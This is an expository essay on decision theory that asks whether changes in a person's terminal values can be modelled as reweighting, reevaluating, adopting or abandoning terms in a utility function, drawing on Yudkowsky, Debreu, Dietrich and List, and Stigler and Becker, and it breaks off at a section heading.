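# Can changes in terminal values be modelled as reweighting or reevaluating a utility function?

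## Terminal values, utility functions and the ways a value can change

A terminal value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, as most parents care about their child's welfare. An instrumental value is something the agent cares about only because it leads to something else the agent values, and money is the usual example. Both kinds change over a lifetime. Changes in instrumental values are easy to explain, since people drop a means once they learn that it no longer works, but changes in terminal values are harder to explain. Decision theory, the standard theory of rational choice, usually starts from an agent with settled ultimate preferences and works out what that agent should do. It describes those preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

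If an agent's terminal values change, its utility function has to change too. The agent may keep the same values but give some of them more weight (reweighting). It may also change how it judges outcomes by one of its values (reevaluation), or adopt a value that did not count before.

Writers on AI safety use the term "value drift" for a change in an agent's terminal values over time, usually an unplanned one. Alignment Forum's *Value Drift* (2024) applies the term more broadly, to people and AI systems whose values or goals change over time, often in ways nobody originally intended. Its examples are a person whose beliefs change with experience and an AI system that starts to interpret its goals differently as it learns. Either could happen without any change in terminal values, so the narrower definition is more useful.

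### Ends and means

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, separates ends from means with a small decision problem. An agent's sister has pneumonia. The agent assigns utility 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's utility times its probability given the action. Giving the drug has expected utility 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3, so the agent gives it. The wish to give penicillin isn't part of the utility function and comes entirely from the probabilities. If the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would fight to keep the sister away from the drug, but its utility function would be the same.

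Outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility, and Yudkowsky treats confusing the two like a type error in programming. He is arguing against a philosopher who holds that a mother helps her son only for the pleasant belief that he is well. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck never gets that belief. If the philosopher replies that she must have attached importance to the decision itself, he has switched from the outcomes she wanted to the expected utility of her act. Any act a utility maximiser chooses has high expected utility, whatever the maximiser's goals are.

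The sister's life can also look like a conditional good, because nobody would give her penicillin if her recovery would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Yudkowsky handles this by assigning utilities to complete outcomes, such as "she recovers and then the Earth is destroyed". Instrumental values then disappear from the model, because actions lead directly to complete outcomes with no steps in between. They return when the model includes causal steps, but only as a planning shortcut. The shortcut has limits, since a person who wants chocolate wants to get into the car, but not by tearing the door off with a steam shovel.

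People do not neatly separate their terminal values from their instrumental ones. Someone may want to ban guns to reduce crime, and want to reduce crime for the sake of lives and happiness. An opponent may share all of those ends and also care about freedom, either as an end or as a means. As Yudkowsky notes, "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief. So if a woman reports that freedom matters more to her than it did ten years ago, that is weak evidence about her terminal values until we know whether she wants freedom for its own sake or for something else.

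### How much the numbers mean

Utility numbers can summarise an agent's preferences only if those preferences are orderly. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives two conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The classic argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer can keep trading her the same three stamps, collecting ten cents each time, until she runs out of money.

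An ordinal utility function represents only the order of an agent's preferences, so any numbers in the right order will do. It doesn't measure how much the agent prefers one option to another. To measure strength of preference, theorists from Frank Ramsey to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known chances. These preferences put utility on the same kind of scale as temperature in Celsius. Differences can be compared (the difference between 41 and 43 degrees is the same as between 27 and 29), but the zero and the size of a degree are conventions.

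An agent with utility function U behaves exactly like one with aU + b, for any positive a and any b. If the sister's survival has a utility of 20 and her death 10, the two actions have expected utilities of 19 and 13 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, and the drug is still the better choice. Other transformations can preserve the order of outcomes and still change behaviour. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1, the agent prefers a sure 0.6 to an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5. Cubing the utilities keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the agent now prefers the gamble, because it is still worth 0.5 while the sure outcome is worth only 0.216.

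An agent's utilities can therefore change without its values changing. If they all doubled, for example, the agent would still have the same preferences.

### Derived and fundamental change

Suppose a woman is offered a choice of two lottery tickets and is indifferent between them. Then she learns that one is this week's winner, and she strongly prefers it. Her preference between the tickets has changed, but she wanted a winning ticket all along. This is a derived change, a change of preference that comes only from new information. In the penicillin problem, it corresponds to new probabilities with the old utilities. Most theorists find such changes unproblematic, and the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain even addiction and fashion without assuming that tastes change.

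A preference is fundamental when no other preference, together with the agent's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. People who are repeatedly asked for their reasons usually reach a point where they just like one thing more than another. Fundamental change occurs if and only if the agent changes, gains or loses at least one fundamental preference.

New information can still cause a change in terminal values. An outgoing man might get a letter telling him that someone he loved has died, and afterwards lose his taste for company. He has not learned that parties are a poor means to some further end. The letter caused the change, but it did not give him the kind of reason that the lottery result gave the ticket-holder. The fact that a person learned something just before a change is therefore not enough to show that the change was derived.

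The content of a preference also doesn't show whether it is terminal or instrumental. Two believers can both want to obey God and do good, but one wants to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks God commands it, while the other wants to do good because he wants to obey God. A preference can also be both, as when a citizen prefers democracy for its own sake and because she thinks it keeps corruption down. She would still prefer democracy if she learned that it doesn't.

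Some philosophers doubt that people have fundamental values that could change. In a 2015 draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Richard Bradley uses the economist Ken Binmore's definition of an intrinsic preference as one that nothing we can learn would change. Bradley sees no reason to believe that people generally have any. Wealth, good looks and health are desirable in most circumstances, but not where they arouse so much envy that others will kill for them. Even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. He adds that an agent can maximise expected utility without intrinsic preferences. Its preferences over actions must fit the value it puts on their consequences, but that value may itself be conditional and open to revision.

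Part of this doubt is about Binmore's definition, which requires immunity to all information. The bereaved man's love of company failed that test, yet before the letter he wanted company for its own sake. Assigning utilities to whole outcomes removes some of the remaining doubt. Wealth with murderous neighbours and wealth without them are different outcomes, so an unchanging utility function can rank them far apart. But Bradley also shows that whole outcomes are hard to specify, using the example of someone deciding whether to buy health insurance. How much a given income is worth in sickness depends on help from friends and family, public services, the person's state of mind and much else, and hardly anyone can spell all of that out before choosing.

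A more radical view is that no preference is fundamental, because each rests on others. The chain of reasons would then have to be either infinite, which a finite mind could not store, or circular. A man who prefers philosophy to finance because he prefers thought to money, and thought to money because he prefers philosophy to finance, has justified neither preference. This seems a good argument for fundamental preferences, provided that preferences are mental states that can be reasons or grounds for one another. Someone who still rejects fundamental preferences can nonetheless distinguish changes that start in a person's beliefs from changes that start in their desires.

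### Weights and scores

To say which part of a utility function has changed, one needs a utility function with parts. A common choice is a weighted sum:

$$U(x) = w_1 v_1(x) + w_2 v_2(x) + \dots + w_n v_n(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is a component value function, which scores outcome $x$ on value $i$ alone. The weight $w_i$ sets how much value $i$ counts relative to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same construction for an architect's client who has to balance cost, sustainability, looks and fire safety.

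The weighted sum makes the strong assumption that how much a better score on one value matters does not depend on the scores on the others. This may not hold in the insurance case, since money may matter more to a sick person, who has to buy services, or less, because there is less to enjoy. Robert Nozick, whom the encyclopedia quotes, raised the deeper worry that reasons have no weights until people assign them while deciding. If he is right about a decision, there was no earlier weight that could have changed. The weighted sum suits agents whose trade-offs are fairly settled from one choice to the next.

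The scores also need a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1. Otherwise, doubling every score on a value and halving its weight would count as a change even though U stays the same. *Reweighting* is a change in the weights while every component value function stays the same. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all of them just changes the unit of U. *Reevaluation* is a change in some $v_i$, so that outcomes score differently on the same value. *Adoption* happens when a value that did not count begins to count, and *abandonment* happens when a value stops counting. Adoption can be written as a weight that rises from zero, but this assumes the agent already had a way of scoring outcomes on something it cared nothing about.

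A woman who cares about career and family is choosing between two jobs. Job A scores 0.9 on career and 0.3 on family, and job B scores 0.4 and 0.8. She gives career a weight of 0.6 and family a weight of 0.4. Job A's weighted total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, and job B's is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56, so she takes A. The table shows three changes to this starting point, each of which would on its own lead her to take B.

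| Change | Job A | Job B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.56 | A |
| Reweighting: career 0.4, family 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.64 | B |
| Reevaluation: A's career score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.56 | B |
| Adoption: free time enters with weight 0.2 (A scores 0.1, B scores 0.7) | 0.68 | 0.70 | B |

In the reweighting case, she still thinks A is far better for her career, but career matters less to her. She switches to B if the weight on career falls below one half, with the rest on family. In the reevaluation case, career matters to her as much as before, but she thinks less highly of what A offers. Perhaps she used to count prestige as success and now counts mastery of a craft. She switches to B if A's career score falls below about 0.73. In the adoption case, the ratio of career weight to family weight stays at three to two. An observer who sees only that she switched from A to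 B cannot tell which of these changes happened. To distinguish a reweighting from a reevaluation, the observer needs to know her preferences over more than two jobs.

The word "reevaluate" is ambiguous in another way. Suppose she finds out that the firm behind job A has frozen promotions, so she lowers A's career score from 0.9 to 0.5. The arithmetic is identical to the reevaluation in the table, and in ordinary English she has "reevaluated" the job. But she is applying an unchanged standard of career success to new facts, so this is a derived change, as in the lottery ticket example, and none of her terminal values has changed. Reevaluation in the sense defined above is a change in the standard itself.

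### Other lists of the ways values change

*A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) draws on an older and broader classification, made by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher in 1967, that partly fits this scheme. It includes the acquisition and abandonment of values. Rescaling, in which some values move up or down relative to others, is close to reweighting. Restandardization, in which people change the scale by which they assess achievement of a value, is close to reevaluation. Redeployment extends a value to new things, which one could model by giving new scores to outcomes the value did not previously apply to. The remaining kind, redistribution, concerns how a value spreads through a society, so it has no counterpart in a single agent's utility function.

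That gap matters for evidence because a country's average values could move a long way while hardly any adult's utility function changed. This would happen if, as the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argues, people form their values mainly before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so that societies change mostly because new generations replace old ones (discussed in van de Poel, 2022, *Understanding value change*). The glossary entry *value change* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, includes both cultural shifts between generations and changes within one lifetime in a single definition.

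Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, list five kinds of change for engineers to watch for: new values, newly relevant values, changed priorities, changed meanings and changed specifications. Their example of changed meaning is privacy, which people once understood as a room of one's own and now commonly understand as control over data. This is a good example of reevaluation because the same situation can score well on one understanding and badly on the other. Their example of new relevance is health, which became a concern in wind turbine design after studies found that turbine noise could harm the health of people living nearby. Presumably the designers valued health all along and learned a fact about turbines, so the change is derived.

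Car safety is the hardest of their examples to classify. Designers used to concentrate on drivers and passengers and have gradually given more attention to cyclists and pedestrians. Van der Weij and colleagues count this as a change of priority between values, but they concede that at a higher level of abstraction it is a new specification of one value, safety. In the weighted sum, the shift is a reweighting if the safety of occupants and the safety of bystanders are separate terms, and a reevaluation if safety is one term that covers both. So whether a change is a reweighting or a reevaluation can depend on how finely someone divided the values beforehand.

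Psychologists often divide values into a fixed set in advance. Shalom Schwartz's theory, probably the most influential in the field, lists ten basic values that he considers universal. As van de Poel points out, the theory leaves no room for new values, only for changes in the relative importance of the ten. A questionnaire that measures only how important each of the ten is to a person will therefore record any change in values as a change in weight. Nickel describes a teenager in 1990s Sacramento who discovers the early internet and comes to value open access and playful affiliation with strangers, without giving up anything he valued before. By the definitions above he has adopted a value, but Schwartz's theory would have to count this as more weight on one of the ten.

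## Theory: when a change of values is only a change of weights

A change of values can be a reweighting only if the agent's preferences fit a weighted sum, both before the change and after it. Many preferences don't. Take a runner who thinks that success matters only if she wins it honestly. She prefers an honest win to an honest loss, but she is indifferent between a dishonest win and a dishonest loss. In a weighted sum, winning adds the same amount to her utility however she does it:

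$$w_1\,[v_1(\text{win}) - v_1(\text{loss})]$$

She prefers the honest win, so this amount must be positive, but she is indifferent when she cheats, so it must also be zero. No weights and scores meet both requirements, so it makes no sense to ask how much weight she gives to winning.

### When preferences fit a weighted sum

The weighted sum fails for the runner because her ranking of race results depends on how she ran. A group of values is *preferentially independent* of the rest if the agent's ranking of outcomes that differ only within the group doesn't depend on the scores those outcomes share on the other values. Decision analysts, who help clients choose between conflicting goals, check for this property before they fit a weighted sum, following *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975). The property has to hold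 for every group of values. For example, if someone values career, family and free time, how much of her career she would give up for a better family life must not depend on how much free time she has.

In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), Gerard Debreu showed when such preferences have an additive form. Suppose at least three values matter to the agent, outcomes can vary smoothly on each value, and the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous (with no sudden jumps in rank between nearly identical outcomes). If every group of values is preferentially independent, there are component value functions whose sum represents the agent's preferences.

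With only two values, independence is not enough. Gonzales demonstrates this with an example, and there are simple ones. Suppose a woman wants a balanced life, so her utility is her career score plus her family score plus the lower of the two. She always prefers more career and always prefers more family, so each value is independent of the other. Write each job as a pair, with career first. She is indifferent between (0, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2), which are both worth 0.4, and between (0.1, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), which are both worth 1.2. If a sum represented her preferences, two equations would hold:

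$$v_1(0) + v_2(0.4) = v_1(0.1) + v_2(0.2)$$

$$v_1(0.1) + v_2(1) = v_1(0.4) + v_2(0.4)$$

Adding the equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves $v_1(0) + v_2(1) = v_1(0.4) + v_2(0.2)$. This would make her indifferent between (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.2), but she prefers the first, which is worth 1, to the second, which is worth 0.8. The requirement that indifferences cancel in this way is called the Thomsen condition. With three or more values it follows from independence, but with two it has to be assumed separately.

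Some preferences that don't look like a weighted sum can be rewritten as one. Suppose the runner's utility is her winning score multiplied by her honesty score, and a dishonest win is worth a tenth of an honest one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and keeps outcomes in the same order, so her preferences have an additive form. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List 2011) uses this step to put a standard utility function from consumer theory into additive form. The step fails for the original runner because dishonesty reduces the value of winning to zero, which has no logarithm. It also preserves only the agent's ranking of sure outcomes. Like cubing the utilities, it can change which gambles she prefers.

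Where a sum really fails, one can merge the values that interact. Dietrich and List suggest a "composite" dimension for similar cases in their own model, and for the runner it would be honest success. Merging affects how we describe later changes. If she stops caring about honesty and comes to want victory by any means, the change is a reevaluation, because a dishonest win rises on the composite value while an honest win stays where it was. In ordinary speech we would probably say that honesty had lost weight with her, but this utility function never had a separate weight for honesty.

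### Why a weight needs a scale

Even where the sum exists, preferences alone don't determine the weights. They determine the component functions only up to a choice of zero for each one and a single unit that all of them share. Preferences can thus determine the product $w_i v_i(x)$, but not how to divide it between the weight and the score. Dietrich and List absorb the weights into the value functions.

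The woman choosing between two jobs gave career a weight of 0.6 and family a weight of 0.4, with both scores running from 0 to 1. Suppose she now redefines the career scale so that the worse of the two jobs scores 0 and the better scores 1. Job B's career score moves from 0.4 to 0 and job A's from 0.9 to 1. The new scale covers only half of the old range, so she has to halve the career weight to 0.3 to keep job A ahead of job B by exactly as much as before. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are about 0.43 for career and 0.57 for family, so family now has the larger weight even though her preferences haven't changed.

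So "career matters more to her than family" is neither true nor false until someone states the scales. The weights compare the value of moving from the bottom to the top of the career scale with the value of moving from the bottom to the top of the family scale. If she says ten years later that career has become less important to her, she may have changed her values, or she may be thinking of a narrower range of careers because every job she now considers is reasonably good.

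The same fact limits what can count as a reevaluation. If every career score doubled while the weight stayed at 0.6, her preferences would change just as they would if the weight had doubled instead. Because the ends of the scale are fixed, this counts as a reweighting. A reevaluation has to change the shape of a component value function, meaning the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes' scores on that value.

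### A test for reweighting

Take two outcomes, x and y, that differ on value i alone. Every other term in the weighted sum is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$U(x) - U(y) = w_i\,[v_i(x) - v_i(y)]$$

If $w_i$ is positive, the sign of this difference depends only on $v_i$. While the weights stay positive, changing them can strengthen or weaken the agent's preference for x, but only a change in $v_i$ can make her prefer y.

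We can apply this to the woman's case by adding a job C with job A's family score of 0.3 and a career score of 0.7.

| Change | Job A | Job C | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.54 | A |
| Reweighting: career 0.4, family 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.46 | A |
| Extreme reweighting: career 0.01, family 0.99 | 0.306 | 0.304 | A |
| Reevaluation: A's career score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.54 | C |
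| Adoption: free time enters with weight 0.2 (A scores 0.1, C scores 0.8) | 0.68 | 0.70 | C |

Her choice between A and C can distinguish a reweighting from a reevaluation, unlike her choice between A and B. If she has only reweighted, she still prefers A to C, even if she now hardly cares about career.

The last row is a complication because she may switch jobs without any change in how she judges careers. If she adopts free time as a value and C offers far more of it, the two jobs no longer differ on career alone. To rule this out, an observer has to compare jobs that match on everything she might have come to care about. The observer also has to rule out a derived change, such as one caused by news of the promotion freeze at firm A.

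A reevaluation doesn't always reverse a preference, so the absence of a reversal doesn't show that she has only reweighted. A finer version of the test compares steps that she originally valued equally. Suppose she regarded the step from a career score of 0.4 to 0.65 as worth the same loss of family life as the step from 0.65 to 0.9. With her original weights, each step adds 0.15 to her utility and makes up for a drop of 0.375 in the family score. After her weights change to 0.4 for career and 0.6 for family, each step makes up for a drop of only about 0.17, but the two are still worth the same. If she would now give up more for the lower step than for the upper one, her judgement of careers has changed, even though she still ranks them in the same order.

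Larger sets of options give further tests. Let job D score 0.6 on career and 0.5 on family. It beats A on family and B on career, but no weighting of career and family makes it the best of the three. With a career weight of w, D is worth 0.5 + 0.1w, while A is worth 0.3 + 0.6w and B is worth 0.8 − 0.4w. A is at least as good as D whenever w is 0.4 or more, and B is at least as good as D whenever w is 0.6 or less. Together these ranges cover every weight. If she once chose A from these three and now strictly prefers D to both of the others, she has done more than reweight career and family.

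The test assumes positive weights. If someone came to regard worldly success as a vice, one could describe her career weight as having fallen below zero, and she would then prefer C to A. But a negative weight reverses every comparison on career alone, so she would also have to prefer a dead-end job to C, other things equal. If she prefers C to both A and the dead-end job, neither a positive nor a negative weight explains her preferences.

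Whether a change counts as a reweighting also depends on how finely we divide the values, as it did with car safety. Suppose job A scores 0.9 on prestige and 0.5 on mastery of a craft, while C scores 0.7 on both. The woman used to count only prestige as career success and now counts only mastery. If career success is a single value, this is a reevaluation, because A's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while C's stays at 0.7. If prestige and mastery are separate values, the weight of prestige falls from 0.6 to 0, the weight of mastery rises from 0 to 0.6, and every score stays the same. The test can therefore rule out a reweighting of a given list of values, but it can't rule out a reweighting of some other list.

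An observer can estimate scores and weights separately by asking two kinds of question. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds to learn the values of a group of people. For each pair of behaviours, people indicate which does better on each named value taken alone, and which they prefer overall. The answers about single values yield a shared set of component value functions (the "grounding"). The overall preferences then yield a set of weights for each cluster of like-minded people.

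The method compares different people at one time and assumes that they nearly agree on what each value means. That assumption may be reasonable within one profession, such as medicine, the paper's example. It would be a bad assumption for one person at two times, because it would rule out most reevaluation in advance. The method's questions would still be useful, though. If the woman ranked careers differently at forty than at thirty when asked about career alone, she would have reevaluated, whether or not her weights had also changed.

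### Values that switch on and off

Dietrich and List built their model for changes of preference that new information doesn't seem to explain, such as a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. They treat each outcome as a point in a space with several dimensions. At any time only some of the dimensions are *motivationally salient*, meaning that they help shape the agent's preferences. A wine drinker might choose by colour, sweetness and price, and later come to care about acidity and oak as well, though he may have had some information about them all along.

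Let D be the set of all dimensions and S the set of salient ones. The model gives the agent a separate preference order for every possible S, although she holds only one of these orders at a time. Two axioms connect them:

1. If two outcomes are the same on every salient dimension, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. If a further dimension becomes salient, her preference between two outcomes can change only if they differ on that dimension.

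The official form of the second axiom is weaker than this simple one. If every possible addition to the salient dimensions would change her preference between two outcomes, the outcomes must differ on at least one dimension that was not salient before.

Dietrich and List call a dimension *effective* if, when it alone is salient, the agent strictly prefers some outcome to another. They prove that, with at least three effective dimensions, the two axioms hold if and only if there are continuous functions $v_1, \dots, v_k$, one for each dimension, such that for every S the agent's preferences follow

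$$u_S(x) = \sum_{j \in S} v_j(x_j)$$

The same functions apply to every S. When a dimension becomes salient, its term enters the sum, and when it stops being salient, its term drops out. With ten dimensions there are 1,024 possible sets S, and the axioms let ten functions of one variable each cover all of them, where otherwise each set might need its own utility function of ten variables.

The proof draws on Debreu's theorem and on a later generalisation in Wakker's *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988). It needs three effective dimensions because two do not rule out cases like the woman who wants a balanced life. Suppose she ranks jobs by career when only career is salient, by family when only family is, and by her utility with the bonus for balance when both are. She satisfies both axioms, but no sum represents her preferences when both are salient.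 Conversely, any agent whose preferences follow the formula satisfies the axioms, however few dimensions are effective.

One of Dietrich and List's examples is a voter who judges platforms by their distance from an ideal position. Suppose positions on economic and social questions each run from 0 to 10, the voter's ideal is 5 on both, and a platform's value is minus its total distance from that ideal on the salient dimensions. Platform x is at 4 on the economy and 1 on social questions, and platform y is at 2 and 5. If only the economy is salient, x is worth −1 and y is worth −3, so the voter prefers x. If only social questions are salient, x is worth −4 and y is worth 0, so the voter prefers y. If both are salient, x is worth −5 and y is worth −3, and the voter again prefers y. The voter's preference changes even though the ideal and the platforms stay the same. The political scientist William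 Riker argued that a skilled manipulator can win support this way, by changing which questions people think an election is about.

Dietrich and List connect the example to the realignment of American parties between 1960 and 2000, when race replaced class as the main divide and several states changed sides. This is weak evidence that individuals change in this way, because much of the electorate of 1960 had died by 2000 and, as Dietrich and List note, parties may move too. Their other illustration, the shift from large cars to small ones as climate change became a public concern, has a similar problem because petrol prices also rose. They presume that a change in preferences would remain after accounting for prices, but they give no data.

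The model is a kind of reweighting in which each value is either fully present or absent. The functions $v_j$ never change, so when two outcomes differ on only one dimension, the agent can move between a preference and indifference but can't reverse the preference. That makes the model much more restrictive than ordinary reweighting. The woman with two jobs has only four possible preference orders, depending on whether career, family, both or neither are salient. When both are salient, she takes job A. She can come to prefer job B only if career stops being salient, and then she must be indifferent between A and C, which have the same family score. If she had merely shifted her weights to 0.4 and 0.6, she would still prefer A to C. If people come to care somewhat less about their careers over the years, this model can't represent that change. Dividing career into many smaller dimensions that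 switch off one at a time would approximate it, but those dimensions would then together act as a weight.

Salience can also change without a change in terminal values. Someone who concentrates on a budget all morning without thinking of her children hasn't stopped valuing them. Dietrich and List deliberately leave open whether a dimension gains salience through attention, understanding, emotion or something else. They apply the model both to lasting changes, such as those after a serious illness, and to brief framing effects. Only the lasting changes look like the adoption or abandonment of a value. We would have to know that a change in salience persists when the person thinks about the neglected value before we could call it value drift.

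Dietrich and List also extend the model to lotteries. If the axioms apply only to sure outcomes, the agent can have a different attitude to risk for each set S of dimensions, so she may be cautious when one set is salient and reckless when another is. A person who becomes more willing to gamble may therefore have changed neither her weights nor her scores for sure outcomes. If the axioms also apply to lotteries, these separate attitudes to risk disappear and the plain sum is enough.

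### A fixed ranking of combinations of reasons

In a later paper, *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2012) drop the sum and describe outcomes by properties they have or lack, such as being healthy or cheap. The agent's *motivational state*, M, is the set of properties that motivate her at the time. This state can change, but the *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties, does not. In state M, she prefers x to y if the weighing relation ranks the properties in M that x has above the properties in M that y has.

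Suppose an agent chooses between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. If both properties matter to the agent, it prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. If only sweetness matters, it prefers the sweet one and no longer distinguishes healthy sweet cakes from unhealthy sweet ones.

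The axioms are similar to the earlier ones, but the second is weaker. It requires only that the agent's preference between two outcomes stay the same when she starts to care about properties that neither outcome has. If both outcomes have a property she starts to care about, her preference may change. This allows values to interact. For the runner, the weighing relation can rank honest success above honesty alone, while ranking success without honesty equal to having neither.

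But suppose the runner stops caring about honesty. Only success now motivates her, so she compares {success} with the empty set, and the weighing relation ranks those two equally. The model therefore implies that she becomes indifferent to winning, when we would expect her to want victory by any means. We can avoid this problem by describing the races in terms of *dishonesty* instead. The weighing relation can then rank {success} above the empty set while ranking dishonest success and dishonest failure equally, so when she stops caring about dishonesty, she wants to win. The two descriptions fit the same races and the same initial preferences, but they lead to different conclusions about what happens when she stops caring about a value. The modeller has to choose between them on psychological grounds, because the formalism allows both.

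A fixed weighing relation also rules out changes that seem possible. Critics of the model give the example of a student choosing between medicine, taught by a great professor, and physics, which involves a lot of mathematics. Suppose her weighing relation ranks every combination that includes a lot of mathematics below the empty set, and doesn't count a great professor against a course. Then she never strictly prefers physics, whether both properties move her, only one does, or neither does. Yet people who dislike mathematics sometimes come to love it, and it is hard to see why that should be irrational. A law of psychology might rule it out, but nobody has found one. The critics conclude that the model describes one kind of preference change and that the weighing relation must sometimes change as well. This seems right, because by the definitions used here the student's change is a reevaluation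 or a reversal in the sign of a weight, and a model that only switches values on and off contains neither.

One could reply that the student has started to notice another property of physics, such as the elegance of its proofs, and that her weighing relation always ranked mathematics with elegance above nothing. Dietrich and List (2013) answer an apparent counterexample this way in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. Then he begins to care whether Bordeaux is served at dinner, which gives him a more sophisticated attitude to food, and he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so the change seems to violate the second axiom. They reply that the sophistication of the food must also have begun to motivate him at the same time. That may well be true of the diner, but anyone who is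 free to add a property after each surprise can save the model from every counterexample.

Dietrich and List respond to the charge of unfalsifiability by arguing that the model has testable consequences when combined with hypotheses about which motivational states are possible, which situations produce them and what the weighing relation is. They add that even one such hypothesis can be enough. For example, if at most three properties can motivate an agent at once, she can sort outcomes into at most eight levels of preference, since three yes-or-no properties have only eight combinations. This is a good reply, but it means the empirical claims come from the added hypotheses. Without some limit on the properties or the states, the idea that values switch on and off explains very little.

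The weighing relation may not even be a consistent ranking. In an example from the 2013 paper, each of three cars has exactly two of the properties fast, big and environmentally friendly. An agent's preferences between the cars can be transitive in every motivational state even though the underlying relation ranks fast above big, big above environmentally friendly, and environmentally friendly above fast. The cycle becomes impossible if there are also cars with just one of the properties and one with none, because an agent moved by all three properties would have to rank the single-property cars in order. So a person's changing preferences need not reflect a stable order of importance, since she may face too few options to rule out a cycle.

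The model may also not describe a change in terminal values at all. If the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference, the agent's most basic preferences never change, only which features of the world motivate her. Dietrich and List accept that the weighing relation can be read as a stable preference between outcomes as the agent perceives them. They think psychology may have to settle which reading is better.

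A small game from the 2012 paper illustrates the missing intermediate weights. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Dietrich and List compare a player moved only by her own payoff, who defects, with a player moved equally by both payoffs, who cooperates. Between these two cases are players who give their own payoff a weight of 1 and the other player's a weight of w, where w is between 0 and 1. If the other player cooperates, such a player's weighted total is 2 + 2w for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the other player defects, it is 3w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting. In both cases she cooperates only if w is above one half. A player whose concern for others grows from 0 to 0.4 has therefore adopted a value but still defects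 every time. Anyone watching only her choices in this game would see no change until w passed one half, when she would seem to convert suddenly.

### Adoption as a weight that rises from zero

With continuous weights, adopting a value needs no separate treatment, because it can be modelled as raising that value's weight from zero. Dietrich and List similarly give non-salient dimensions zero weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues can't model adoption this way because they require every weight to lie strictly between 0 and 1.

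The convention is useful because it lets one formula cover both a slow growth of interest and a sudden conversion. It also makes predictions, because the component value function exists before the weight does. Suppose a man has never cared about animal suffering but could always have ranked ten dishes by how much suffering they cause. If he comes to care about it, the old ranking should predict which dishes he gives up first. If he gives up others instead, and his beliefs about farming haven't changed, then something more than a rising weight is involved.

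This only works if the man could have given the ranking beforehand. The wine drinker who knew about acidity and oak is a similar case. But people often learn to judge by a value while they are coming to hold it. A convert's sense of what counts as holy, or a new parent's sense of what is good for a child, may form along with the concern. Saying that the component value function was already there with a weight of zero is then only a notation, since no fact about the person before the change determined which function was the right one. The difficulty is greatest where the value involves a concept the person did not yet have.

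The claim that all change is reweighting becomes nearly empty if the sum includes every value anyone could hold, nearly all of them with zero weight. A defender could still propose this so that no change falls outside the sum. But the list of values would then include the agent's entire old utility function and her entire new one, whatever they are. Any reevaluation, even a total conversion, would count as a reweighting because she has moved all of her weight from the old function to the new one.

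We would learn little from such a list. In the woman's case, the values could be *getting job A*, *getting job B* and *getting job C*, where each job scores 1 on its own value and 0 on the other two. Weights of 0.66, 0.56 and 0.54 reproduce her original utilities. When she reevaluates job A and its utility falls to 0.42, the weight on *getting job A* also falls to 0.42, and every score stays the same. The test for reweighting can't detect anything with this list, because A and C differ on two values instead of one. Every utility function over a finite set of outcomes has a list like this (if some utilities are negative, adding a constant to all of them makes the weights positive). Saying that her values change only by reweighting would then amount to saying that she has a utility function before and after the change.

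The claim that only the weights change is stronger when the list of values is short and fixed in advance. Ten values have ten weights, but only their ratios matter, so nine numbers are free to vary. A utility function over a hundred outcomes has 98 free numbers once its zero and unit are fixed. The claim that nine numbers account for every change in a person's preferences between those outcomes could easily turn out false, whereas with a hundred values on the list it would rule out almost nothing. Schwartz's theory does limit the list to ten basic values, but testing the claim would require asking the same people about particular outcomes before and after the change.

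## Theory: explaining the change while the utility function stays fixed

A bolder view than reweighting is that the whole utility function stays fixed, including its weights. Stigler and Becker (1977) take this view of people in general in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They propose that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people, so economists should explain differences in behaviour by looking for differences in prices and incomes. They admit that nobody could prove this directly, but defend it by its results, arguing that an economist who explains a puzzle by a change in tastes usually stops looking for anything better. They call explanations based on changing tastes "ad hoc arguments that disguise analytical failures".

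### Stable tastes for hidden goods

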